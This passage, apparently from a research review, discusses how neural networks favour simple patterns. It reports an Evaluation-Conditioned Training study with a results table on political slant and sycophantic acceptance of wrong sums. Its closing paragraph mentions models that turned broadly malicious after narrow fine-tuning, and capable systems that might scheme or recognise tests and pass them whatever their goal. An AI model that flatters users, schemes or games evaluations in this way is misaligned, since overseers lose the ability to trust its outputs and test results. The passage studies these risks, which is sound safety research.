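If networks prefer simple patterns, scattered mistakes in the feedback may do little harm, because the intended behaviour is simpler than the intended behaviour plus a list of exceptions. Systematic mistakes may do more harm, because they can form a simple pattern of their own, such as "agree with the user" when raters often reward agreement. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling the model about such mistakes. Each training example comes with a description of the evaluator who judged it, and after training the model receives a description of an ideal evaluator.

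In one experiment, an eight-billion-parameter model was trained only on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and was then given the new label "UNBIASED". In the other, a seven-billion-parameter model judged whether a user's answer to a simple sum was right, and the label indicated how easily the user could sway the evaluator.

| Training | Even-handed on politics | Accepted wrong sums | Overall accuracy on sums |
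|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Flawed feedback, no labels | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Flawed feedback, shuffled labels | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Flawed feedback, correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Only correct labels helped, so the benefit didn't come from the extra text. On politics, correct labels recovered a little under half of what the slanted training had destroyed. On sums, the average combines two different outcomes, with six of nine runs learning to use the labels well and three staying as sycophantic as before.

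The test on sums is also easier than it looks. In training, accepting a wrong answer earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the evaluator, and rejecting it earned 1. Without labels, flattery and honesty therefore earned the same on average. With labels, honesty already earned more for half the evaluators, and the model only had to extend that trend to stricter ones. Many other rules would have fitted the labelled examples and done something arbitrary with a new label. Most runs extended the trend, as a bias towards regular patterns would predict, but three of the nine failed, which is too many for anyone to rely on this result.

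### How far the clustering goes

These experiments support the narrow claim that when several patterns of behaviour fit the training data, results cluster around the ones the network can represent easily. A uniform count over goals would not predict this clustering. In language models, pretraining is the most likely source of these easily represented patterns, but nobody has quite shown it. Nadaf found his shared directions in a model that had already had instruction training, which could have created or reshaped them. The game agents had no pretraining, so their preferences came from the network's design and its training on the games.

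A cluster can also be harmful, as it was for the models that became broadly malicious after training on a few thousand examples of bad advice. The preference for general over narrow misbehaviour is weak evidence about whether training favours an honest model or a schemer, which no experiment here measured. Ordinary tests exposed all the misaligned models, but a much more capable system might recognise the tests and pass them whatever its goal. It might also revise its goals by reasoning about them, so different clusters may form in such systems.
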